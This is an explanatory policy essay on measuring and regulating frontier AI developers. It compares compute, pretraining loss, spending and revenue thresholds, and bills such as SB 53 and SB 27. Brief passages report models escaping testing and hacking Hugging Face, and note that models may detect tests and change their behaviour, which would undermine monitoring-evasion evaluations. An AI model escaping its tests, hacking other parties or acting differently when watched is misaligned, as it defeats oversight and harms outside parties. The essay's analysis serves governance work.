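Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be simple but thinks loss is still harder to game than most other plausible measures. Larsen and colleagues prefer loss to a vaguer promise to write a convincing safety case, because loss is at least a concrete number. Compute is harder to game than either loss or a safety case.

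An inspector could make cheating harder by measuring the loss before and after a short period of further training on ordinary text. That training would, for example, teach a model to write Z again. Measuring the loss on several kinds of text that the company had not seen would also help. These checks require access to the pretrained model, which companies guard closely.

### Putting companies on the same scale

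OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining losses are not comparable, partly because each company uses a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, so splitting the same text into more tokens lowers the loss.

Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities add up to 100 for each. Loss is the average per token, so it is 1.00 for a company that splits the passage into 100 tokens and 0.77 for one that splits it into 130. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so if the limit were set on loss per token, Anthropic's models would look much closer to it than equally good OpenAI models.

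A simple solution is to divide by the number of characters instead of tokens. Both models in the example then score 0.25. Ivanov adjusted for the same problem when comparing models from different companies. OpenAI employees replied to the complaint by saying that adjusting would not be hard and that the company had not yet made a specific proposal.

A change of tokenizer can also matter within one company. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that its graph may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer tokens and a higher loss per token. The graph might therefore hide some of the improvement in pretraining after GPT-4 and exaggerate the similarity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4o and the later models in Kaplan's comparison came after the switch, so this problem shouldn't affect them.

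The test text is harder to standardize. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own code, and some code is more repetitive and so easier to predict. According to oaoage, Kaplan says that only the slopes of the companies' curves can be compared. A common limit would also need comparable loss values, because two companies can improve at the same rate from very different starting points.

An independent body could assemble a shared test from recent text that no model has trained on. In Ivanov's study, using web pages, code or a miscellaneous mix for the test made little difference, although results on individual collections agreed less closely. A broad mixture would therefore probably work for general language models. A limit on text loss would not work for a model like Evo 2, which predicts DNA, so specialized biology models would need a different rule.

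An independent evaluator would also have to run the test. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's proposals include no outside checks, while Kaplan's post suggests placing evaluators inside the companies and using independent testers. Until an independent evaluator measures every company's models on the same text, a single limit would correspond to a different level of ability at each company.

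## Should the rule attach to the developer instead of the model?

Training compute, test scores and pretraining loss each describe a single model. An entity-based rule instead applies to a company based on its own characteristics, such as how much it spends on AI research. It can cover what the company does with all its models, how it protects its secrets and how it supervises its staff.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the main case for regulating the developer in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They compare AI companies to banks. American regulators treat banks differently according to their size, because financial products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, regulators can approve medicines one at a time, because a maker's later actions rarely make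 a medicine more dangerous once it has left the factory. Dean Ball, a longtime critic of compute thresholds, now works at OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify*, a later Carnegie report.

### Risks outside a single model

Some dangers don't come from the features of any model. A company might guard a secret training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. An employee might sabotage the systems that the company relies on for safety.

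Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a very capable AI agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. Separate tests might show little danger in either, but the agent could use the weaker model's information. A company could also run hundreds of small models in parallel, each trained with far less compute than a threshold allows.

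A company's internal use of its models matters too, because if it relies on a model with hidden faults to build the next model or watch for intruders, the faults can spread to everything else it makes. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, after its models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That danger arose during the company's own testing, so rules that apply only at release would have come too late.

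Model-based rules also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat many leading models at programming and mathematics, but almost certainly used too little compute for SB 1047 to cover it. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that future models may keep learning while people use them, which would make it hard to tell one model from the next. An entity-based rule could avoid this problem by requiring a company to report regularly on any major new abilities in its systems, whether or not it calls them new models.

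A rule triggered by dangerous capabilities also gives companies a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring the company under the law. A rule based on company size doesn't create this incentive, because it applies whatever the company finds.

These are good arguments for duties that cover the whole company, but they don't all support choosing companies by size. A law could cover every developer that has trained at least one model above a compute threshold, and regulate the developer's security and internal use of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could be a sensible intermediate step.

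### Training spread over many sites

Ball made a separate argument against compute thresholds in autumn 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Developers have good reasons to spread a training run over several data centers. Large companies can draw electricity from more than one place, and universities could pool the few chips each owns.

Spreading a training run across several cloud companies doesn't change its total compute, so a threshold still applies, but the total becomes harder for outsiders to see. American officials have considered making cloud companies identify any customer who buys enough computing to train a very large model. If a customer splits the work, each company might see too little of it for that requirement to apply.

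Ball did not expect the leading companies to hide their training this way, and was unsure whether the method would ever work across different suppliers. The argument therefore concerns enforcement against a few evasive developers, but it weakens one of compute's main advantages, that outsiders can check it. An entity-based rule might help a little, because a company's accounts should include its payments to every supplier, though someone determined to hide a training run would probably hide the spending too.

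### Spending, total compute or revenue?

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. It counts only spending on broadly trained models meant to roughly match human reasoning across many kinds of task, so spending on a weather model would not count. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

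A spending threshold misses developers who do dangerous work cheaply. At the chip prices quoted earlier, $100 million pays for about fourteen training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. If methods improve 3× a year and computing per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, the cost of a given capability falls about 4.2× a year, or 73× in three years. A spending threshold meant to catch everyone who could build a particular dangerous model would therefore need a safety margin of 73 for three years of progress, compared with 27 for a compute threshold.

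Ball and Ramakrishnan expect an entity-based threshold to need fewer changes, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. That is probably right if the law is meant only to monitor the leading companies. Even then, a threshold of $1 billion may soon be too low. Anthropic spent nearly ten times that on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, though part of the money went to serving customers.

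Lawmakers also have to say which spending counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends itemized accounts of all a project's costs, with two exceptions: work done only to reduce risks to society, and existing open resources. Excluding safety work avoids discouraging it, but gives companies a reason to label ordinary research as safety research. Excluding open resources means a company that starts from an open model doesn't have to count what somebody else spent to train it.

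A law could instead apply to companies based on the total computing they use in a year. Ten thousand H100 chips can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations a year at top speed, and a company could use them for experiments and many medium-sized models without any single run reaching 10²⁶ operations. This rule would cover that company. It would also cover cloud companies that rent out chips and popular services that run harmless models for millions of people, unless the law excluded them. It would still not cover a small developer with very efficient methods.

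Revenue is the easiest of the three to check, because companies already record it. It shows which companies can afford to comply, but it is a weak indicator of danger. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors may have almost no revenue, far less than a supermarket chain.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report behind SB 53, calls generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable" because they could overlook small but influential companies, such as China's DeepSeek, and cover huge firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. A threshold based on employee numbers could also miss OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which may be fairly small by that measure. The objection is to measures that ignore how the AI industry works, so it applies less to a threshold based on spending on AI research.

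The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, sorts developers of very large models into two tiers by revenue and AI spending. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), a developer is in the large tier if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. The very large tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, the figures cover the previous 36 months. A laboratory that spent billions before it sold anything would be in neither tier, because it would not meet the revenue condition. That is an odd gap in a law about catastrophic risk, because a model can be dangerous before it earns money.

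### How SB 53 uses revenue

California applies its revenue test only to developers that have met the compute threshold. Such a developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue, from any kind of business, in the previous calendar year. Legislators first set the cutoff at $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to the California Assembly (2025). They raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis.

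Every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, whatever its revenue. The text in AGORA allows 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Whistleblower protections also apply regardless of revenue, according to the law firm WSGR.

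A large developer must also follow its published safety framework and review it every year. The framework must cover security, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company. When the developer releases a frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, according to the California Legislature.

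Much of this resembles what supporters of entity-based rules want, but the duties still concern the company's frontier models, those above the compute threshold. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the law would not require release reports for them even if a larger model and high revenue made Anthropic a large frontier developer. Replacing the revenue test with a spending test wouldn't change this unless the duties also covered smaller models.

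### A rich laboratory and a small firm

Lab A spends $3 billion a year on AI research and has $200 million in revenue. It uses very efficient methods to train one of the world's strongest models with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Firm B spends $120 million a year on AI research and has $20 million in revenue. It trains a general-purpose model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but its methods are so outdated that the model is harmless and no better than ordinary models from 2024. Neither company has used more compute to train any other model.

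| Rule | Lab A, strong model | Firm B, harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP for one model | Exempt | Covered |
| More than $1 billion a year on AI research | Covered | Exempt |
| More than $500 million in revenue | Exempt | Exempt |
| SB 53 | Exempt | Covered, with the lighter duties |

The compute rule misses Lab A and wrongly covers Firm B, while the spending rule classifies both correctly. The revenue rule also misses Lab A, because the lab's money comes from investors. SB 53 misclassifies both companies in the same way as the compute rule, though it burdens Firm B less.

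But this example favors the spending rule. If Firm B learned Lab A's methods, it could train an equally strong model for about $42 million, and all four rules would exempt it.

### Small firms, rich firms and open models

The most serious objection to entity-based rules is that a small firm might build something dangerous. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* makes this point well in its critique of the revenue test, arguing that a 10²⁶ FLOP model is no safer because "a lean startup trained it".

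Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading companies will still pose special risks, so regulators need to watch them whatever happens elsewhere. They concede that entity-based rules may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and that they don't have a very good answer for developers behind the frontier. A second entity-based rule might work if only a few such firms built, say, risky biology models. Otherwise, governments might have to invest heavily in defenses, or restrict who may possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty.

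The warning time could be short. If costs fall by a factor of 4.2 each year, a capability that costs $1 billion to develop today would cost $100 million about nineteen months from now.

A rich firm that does only low-risk work is a smaller problem. Out of Control cites figures showing that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024. Nearly all of them will license a model instead of training one, so SB 53 won't treat them as large frontier developers. A spending threshold limited to general-purpose AI research would also exclude most of them. If it did cover a harmless company, compliance costs of $5 million a year would be at most 0.5% of an AI budget above $1 billion. Mistakenly covering such a company would therefore be much less of a burden than mistakenly covering a startup under a compute threshold, as long as the rule imposes only the duties appropriate to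 a filter.

Companies might also restructure to stay exempt, for example by dividing $1.5 billion of research equally among three subsidiaries. Bank regulators deal with this by treating companies under common control as one, and SB 53 does the same when it adds up affiliates' revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan think evasion would be obvious anyway, because so few companies work at the frontier. Regulators would have more trouble with a large company that pays an independent startup to train a model for it, since neither controls the other. Out of Control warns that size thresholds can encourage this kind of outsourcing and discourage companies from growing past the limit.

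Open models pose a different problem for an entity-based rule. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, other people can modify the model without telling anyone, and most of those people will be too small for the rule to cover. Out of Control raises the concern that SB 53 could make the original developer report on other people's changes. That seems unlikely on a plain reading, because the duty to report applies when the developer itself deploys a model, but a sentence clarifying this would do no harm.

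Model-based rules are also hard to apply to open models. A law that counts the compute used to train the original model may cover thousands of people who make trivial changes to it, while a law that counts only the compute they add will cover almost none of them. Under either kind of rule, the best time to act is before the original developer publishes the model. A regulator could require the developer to test how dangerous the model could become if others train it further, and to consider the result before deciding whether to publish. However, a company of any size can ignore this requirement if it publishes its model from another country and does no business where the law applies.

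## Do several proxies together allow looser limits?

A compute threshold misses efficient methods, a limit on pretraining loss misses reinforcement learning, and a spending test misses small firms that work cheaply. A law that used several of these measures might be able to set each one more loosely, because the others could catch some of what it misses. How much more loosely depends on whether the measures miss different cases, and the extra rules also have drawbacks.

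### Adding up the gains

The formula for a limit on compute alone multiplies several factors together. On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, so roughly:

capability ≈ log₁₀(training compute) + efficiency gain + post-training gain

Capability here means the compute a developer would need today to match the model. The gains from more efficient training methods and better post-training are both measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Suppose somebody trains a model with 10²³ FLOP, using methods a hundred times as efficient as today's, and better post-training gives another factor of ten. The model then matches one trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP, because 23 + 2 + 1 = 26.

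Suppose the danger point is 26 and the law limits only compute. Over three years under the limit, methods improving 10× a year and a tenfold gain from post-training could together add 4 orders of magnitude, so the limit has to be 26 − 4 = 22, or 10²² FLOP. If other rules held the two gains to 1.5 orders of magnitude, for example by slowing the improvement in methods to about 2.2× a year and keeping the gain from post-training to about 3×, the limit could rise to 24.5, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

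These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured how far such rules would reduce either gain. At the chip prices quoted earlier, a run at the lower limit costs about $7,000 and one at the higher limit about $2.2 million. The lower limit would have ruled out at least six of the seven systems in the earlier table, from TinyLlama to Llama 3.1 405B, while the higher limit would have ruled out only Llama 3.1 405B.

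Some evidence suggests that the terms are separate. Ivanov found that open models with the same pretraining loss still improved, at about half the rate of the best open models overall. Pretraining and everything after it therefore seem to contribute about equally to progress, at least in open models, so a rule that covers only one of them would miss about half of that progress.

The sum is only an approximation. Gundlach and colleagues found that many methods help large runs more than small ones, so the efficiency gain would probably be smaller under a low limit. The terms also affect each other, because a company that can't use more compute will put more effort into methods and post-training, which makes those gains larger than past trends suggest. This is a good reason to restrict or measure all the terms at once.

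### What the looser limit costs

Both limits in the example allow the same capability on the last day they are in force, because both start from a danger point of 26. The higher limit helps developers before then. On the first day, it allows a model with a capability of 24.5, while the lower one allows only 22. It also helps with work that gains little from general progress in language models, such as a DNA model that needs a large training run.

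The higher limit comes with rules that hold back better methods, so developers would need far more compute for the same result. The most capable model allowed under the lower limit would eventually cost about $7,000 to build with those methods, but $2.2 million under the higher limit's rules. A startup might reasonably prefer the lower limit and the better methods, if it could wait for them.

Rules that measure the hidden gains instead of limiting them avoid this loss. If a regulator could confirm that a developer's methods were no better than today's and that post-training could add at most one order of magnitude, that developer could safely use 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer with much better methods would get a lower limit. No one would have to stop research, but the regulator would need to see the methods that companies guard most closely.

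Verification also costs money. Larsen and Dean describe what a company would have to do to verify a cap on the share of its compute used for capabilities research. The company would log every job its chips run, including the chip-hours, owner, code and data. AI classifiers and people would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

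Larsen and Dean think their basic method would not withstand a company that tried hard to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, a company capped at 20% might really use 26%, which is 1.3 times its allowance, or about a tenth of an order of magnitude. That is small compared with the 2.5 orders of magnitude the extra rules have to save in the example. We know much less about how far a cap on research compute would slow the improvement in methods.

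Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many developers the extra rules cover and how much they cost each one. Suppose the higher limit allows 150 more low-risk models a year, worth an average of $2 million each, for a total of $300 million. If the rules cost 200 developers $1 million each, the net gain is $100 million, but at $1.5 million each there is no gain. A lawmaker could apply the expensive rules only to the few companies that invent most new methods, but the higher limit would then be unsafe if another developer made a breakthrough.

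The higher limit is also more dangerous if the other rules fail. If the hidden gains reach 4 orders of magnitude, a model trained at the limit has a capability of 28.5, more than 300 times past the danger point. A regulator who only partly trusted the rules could allow for 3 orders and set the limit at 10²³ FLOP.

### Either test or both

Lawmakers can combine two tests with an "either" rule, which covers a model that meets at least one of them, or a "both" rule, which covers only a model that meets both.

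Suppose each of two tests misses 20% of dangerous models and flags 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. A rule that flags a model when either test does will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of dangerous models and flag 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of harmless ones. A rule that flags a model only when both tests do will miss 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of dangerous models and flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmless ones.

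| Rule | Relation between the tests' errors | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | – | 20% | 10% |
| Either | Independent | 4% | 19% |
| Both | Independent | 36% | 1% |
| Either | Correlation of 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| Both | Correlation of 0.5 | 28% | 5.5% |
| Either or both | Identical | 20% | 10% |

If the two tests always make the same mistakes, combining them achieves nothing.

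Among 1,000 models, ten of them dangerous, one test would miss two dangerous models and flag 99 harmless ones. If two such tests make independent errors, a rule that flags a model when either test does would usually miss none or one, and would flag about 188 harmless models. A rule that requires both tests to flag a model would miss three or four and flag about ten harmless ones. The "either" rule suits a filter, where a false alarm means some testing, and the "both" rule suits duties that are expensive to impose by mistake. A common proposal uses compute to decide who must test, and test results to decide what they must do next. This is a "both" rule for the later duties, because a model must meet both criteria before they apply.

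None of these rules is better than a single test on both kinds of error. To improve on both, the regulator has to use an "either" rule and loosen each test. If scores on both tests follow bell curves, loosening each test until it misses 45% of dangerous models means it flags only about 2% of harmless ones. Together, the two tests miss 20% of dangerous models, the same as one strict test, but flag fewer than 5% of harmless models instead of 10%.

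This is the best case for using several proxies, and it depends heavily on the errors being independent. If their correlation is 0.5, the regulator can loosen each test only until it misses about 31% of dangerous models, and the pair flags about 8% of harmless ones. That is only slightly better than the 10% that one test flags, even before counting the cost of running the second test.

If a developer must stay under several ceilings at once, the rule is also an "either" rule, because exceeding any one of them breaks the law. The arithmetic is the same, except that a false alarm now stops a harmless model.

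### Europe's list and America's biology threshold

The EU's AI Act uses an "either" rule to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk, because the Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold. Annex XIII lists the criteria for doing so: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, the model's reach among businesses, and the number of registered users.

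These seven criteria amount to far fewer independent ones. Training compute depends on the number of parameters and the amount of data, so the first three criteria mostly measure the same thing. An efficient small model with a well-chosen training set would score low on nearly everything these three measure. Test results add much more information because they reflect better methods and post-training. The number of users gives some indication of how far harm could spread, but little indication of whether a model could help somebody make a weapon.

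The Annex gives a cutoff only for reach. It presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. It also doesn't say how the Commission should weigh the criteria. That lets the Commission cover an unusual model that no formula would have covered, but a developer training a model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can't be sure whether the law will apply to it.

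President Biden's executive order is the clearest real example of a second proxy that permits a looser limit. It set a threshold of 10²³ operations for biology models, which covered models like the protein model ESM3, and a threshold of 10²⁶ for general models. To cover ESM3 with a single threshold, the government would have had to set it at about 10²⁴, which dozens of models exceeded by mid-2025.

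The lower threshold raised few false alarms among chatbots because it didn't apply to them. But the order's definition covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data, so a developer could spend 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on DNA and 6 × 10²⁴ on ordinary text without triggering the biology threshold, even though the DNA training alone would use twice the compute used for Evo 2. Counting only the operations spent on biological data would close this gap, though AlphaFold, at about 10²⁰ FLOP, would have been exempt either way.

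### Kaplan's set of measures

Kaplan criticized a limit based on pretraining loss and proposed a broader set of measures. According to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he would keep loss as an early warning. He would add a general capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved in it. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes these three additions as a replacement for a cap on loss. The two accounts are compatible if companies use loss as a warning and not as a limit.

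Using several proxies makes most sense if a model is covered when it meets any one of them. Faisal quotes Kaplan as saying that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. A low loss is therefore a reason to look closely at a model, but regulators shouldn't exempt a model just because its loss is high. If a law covered only models with both a low loss and a high capability score, o3 could escape because its loss is fairly high, which is the mistake Kaplan wanted to avoid.

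The measures seem to provide different information. According to Anthropic's own figures, as reported by 机器之心, an unreleased model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and a capability score of 175.8. Claude Fable 5.2, released later, had almost the same loss, 0.237, but scored 179.4. Judged by loss alone, the two models would have looked about equal. There is also a practical reason to keep both measures, because the August model's loss was available before reinforcement learning began, while its score could be measured only once the model was finished.

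The same figures include an unreleased November model that scored 186.3, nearly seven points above Fable 5.2. A law that required testing only for released models would have missed the company's most capable one. Kaplan wants independent evaluators to work inside companies with access much like an employee's, so they can test models before release. Without that access, the other measures would apply mainly to models that are no longer the company's best.

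Kaplan also published some evidence about the effects of restricting only pretraining. Anthropic gave four models from the same round of post-training an automated audit for misaligned behavior, in which lower scores are better. The scores improved steadily with the strength of the pretrained model, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If that pattern holds, a limit on pretraining could leave companies with models that behave worse at the same level of capability. Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is weak, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. The audit also covered only four models from one company, which is too few to settle the question.

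### The AI Futures Project's options

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, sets out several ways for the US government to slow the leading AI companies. The first is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers.

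A longer-lasting option would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. Missing either minimum would break the rule. Companies would also have to publish the results of the safety research and most of its code. Auditors would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a company that used its safety compute for capabilities research would be giving the results to its competitors.

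These two minimums leave 5% for capabilities research. The project assumes that safety research would contribute as much to capabilities as another 5%, for an effective total of 10%. In an example by Larsen and Dean, a company under no restrictions uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. Falling from 64% to 10% would cut this compute by about 0.8 orders of magnitude. Researchers would presumably run their most useful experiments first, so the improvement in methods would slow by less than that.

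Another option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. Under the last option, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. The project considers this option the ideal and the others imperfect proxies for risk. But risk estimates are subjective, and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked, whereas a compute rule treats all the leading companies alike.

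These options are mostly a sequence, starting with the simplest. The August plan recommended choosing between the compute minimums and the delay on using new models. By November, elifland and romeo (2026), who had worked on the idea, had moved toward combining them. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, they conclude that using both would be best, politics aside. A cap on research compute slows progress immediately, while a delay matters more later, when AI does much of the research. They don't think the difference is large, and would support whichever policy was more feasible.

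Both rules reduce the speed at which methods improve, but at different times. The additive argument therefore fits this combination better than the error rates do, because those apply to tests that sort models into dangerous and harmless.

### SB 27

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is the first bill that would put this combination into law. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on December 7, 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta is one of its sponsors, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

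According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill covers only developers that have both spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A covered developer would have to keep its frontier research below a set percentage of its compute. It would also have to wait before using a new model to automate that research, though it could test the model and sell access to it in the meantime. The bill currently leaves both the percentage and the waiting period blank.

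In the earlier comparison, SB 27 would correctly cover Lab A, which built a strong model, and exempt Firm B, which built a harmless one, while SB 53 does the opposite. SB 27 would also exempt a startup that trained a single 10²⁵-operation model for $7 million, so it addresses David Sacks's objection about startups much better than a lower compute threshold would.

Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that Anthropic's draft federal bill has both a 10²⁵ compute threshold and a $500 million revenue test. The bill would spare most startups if it covers only developers that meet both.

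But a rule that requires crossing both thresholds misses every case that either one misses, and Lifland and colleagues consider this SB 27's main weakness. The cap and the waiting period apply only to models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could do its AI research with smaller ones. They think methods are already improving fast enough for a new model below that threshold to outperform the older, larger models that the waiting period would allow. The $1 billion threshold also counts only spending connected with models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company might avoid the whole law by moving work to smaller models. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

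Even so, they support the bill and think it might delay dangerous AI by a year or so, an estimate they call quite optimistic. (They have advised one of the bill's sponsors.) In the additive formula, a year's delay is worth about half an order of magnitude if methods improve 3× a year, or one order at 10× a year. If SB 27 worked as well as its supporters hope, it would therefore justify raising a fixed training limit by a factor of 3 to 10. The example raised the limit by a factor of 300, from 10²² to 3 × 10²⁴, which needed extra rules worth 2.5 orders.

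A companion bill, AB 1, takes a simpler approach. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it would lower SB 53's threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP and place independent evaluators inside companies. The threshold would select the companies, and the evaluators could look for dangers that the operation count doesn't show.

### When the errors move together

The numbers for "either" and "both" rules are most favorable when the proxies fail for different reasons, but many of the measures in these proposals share a cause of failure. Compute, parameters and research spending all rise with a company's budget, and all of them miss a developer who copies good methods on a small budget. A capability score and a test of whether a model evades monitoring could both be wrong if the model detects tests and changes its behavior. Loss on ordinary text is less prone to this problem, so it complements a capability score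 better than another test would.

Enforcement also connects the proxies. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that to enforce nearly any restriction on AI research, including a delay on using new models, regulators need to verify how companies use their compute. A company can otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

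Suppose a company has a 10% chance of hiding enough computing to defeat every rule, and separate, independent weaknesses bring each rule's total chance of failure to 20%. Two rules then fail together about 11% of the time, rather than the 4% expected if their failures were fully independent. A third rule lowers this only to about 10.1%, and no number of further rules could lower it below 10%. After the second rule, regulators would do better to spend money on finding hidden chips than on adding more rules.

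### Complexity, gaming and official discretion

Extra tests make a law harder to follow. Under a compute threshold, a developer knows before training whether the law will apply. Small developers keep that certainty under a "both" rule that includes compute, since anyone below the threshold is exempt regardless of the other test. Under an "either" rule, a developer below the threshold may learn months later, from a test score, that its model is covered.

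Each term also needs a definition. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work, would be effective and easy to apply. They propose a more complicated one so that companies can still do safety research and serve customers. In unclear cases, they would rather count harmless work than leave out work that speeds up AI. If the exemptions for safety work and product development prove too hard to judge, they would drop one or both. That seems right, because an exemption is worth having only if an auditor can apply it consistently.

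A "both" rule is easier to avoid than an "either" rule, since a company needs to avoid crossing only one of the thresholds. As 机器之心 reports, Kaplan argues that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss. To lower its general capability score, it would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results. If crossing either threshold triggered the law, a company would gain little from manipulating only its loss.

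Using several measures together doesn't prevent every trick. Under SB 27, each developer could choose how to measure its computing power, and Lifland and colleagues expect companies with several kinds of chip to take advantage of this. Suppose half of a company's chips are new models that are three times as fast as the old ones on paper but only twice as fast in practice. If the company does all its frontier research on the old chips, it can report that research as 25% of its compute when the true share is 33%. A standard method for converting between chips would remove most of this problem, but the bill doesn't require independent verification of the reports until October 2028, a year and a half after the cap begins.

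Giving officials discretion can correct some of these failures. From July 2027, SB 27 would let California's emergency services office limit the speed of AI progress in other ways or set a minimum amount of compute for safety. Officials could respond to a loophole in months without waiting for a new law, but they could also use the power badly or fail to use it. Mowshowitz supports the bill but would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it poorly or too aggressively.

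The danger of giving officials discretion depends on what they can do with it. If the European Commission wrongly designates a harmless model, the developer faces extra reports and tests and can ask for a reassessment. An office that can cap the capability of new models could stop years of useful work by mistake, or favor one company over another. It makes sense to give officials wide discretion over which models to examine, but to require published criteria and a quick appeal before they forbid anything.
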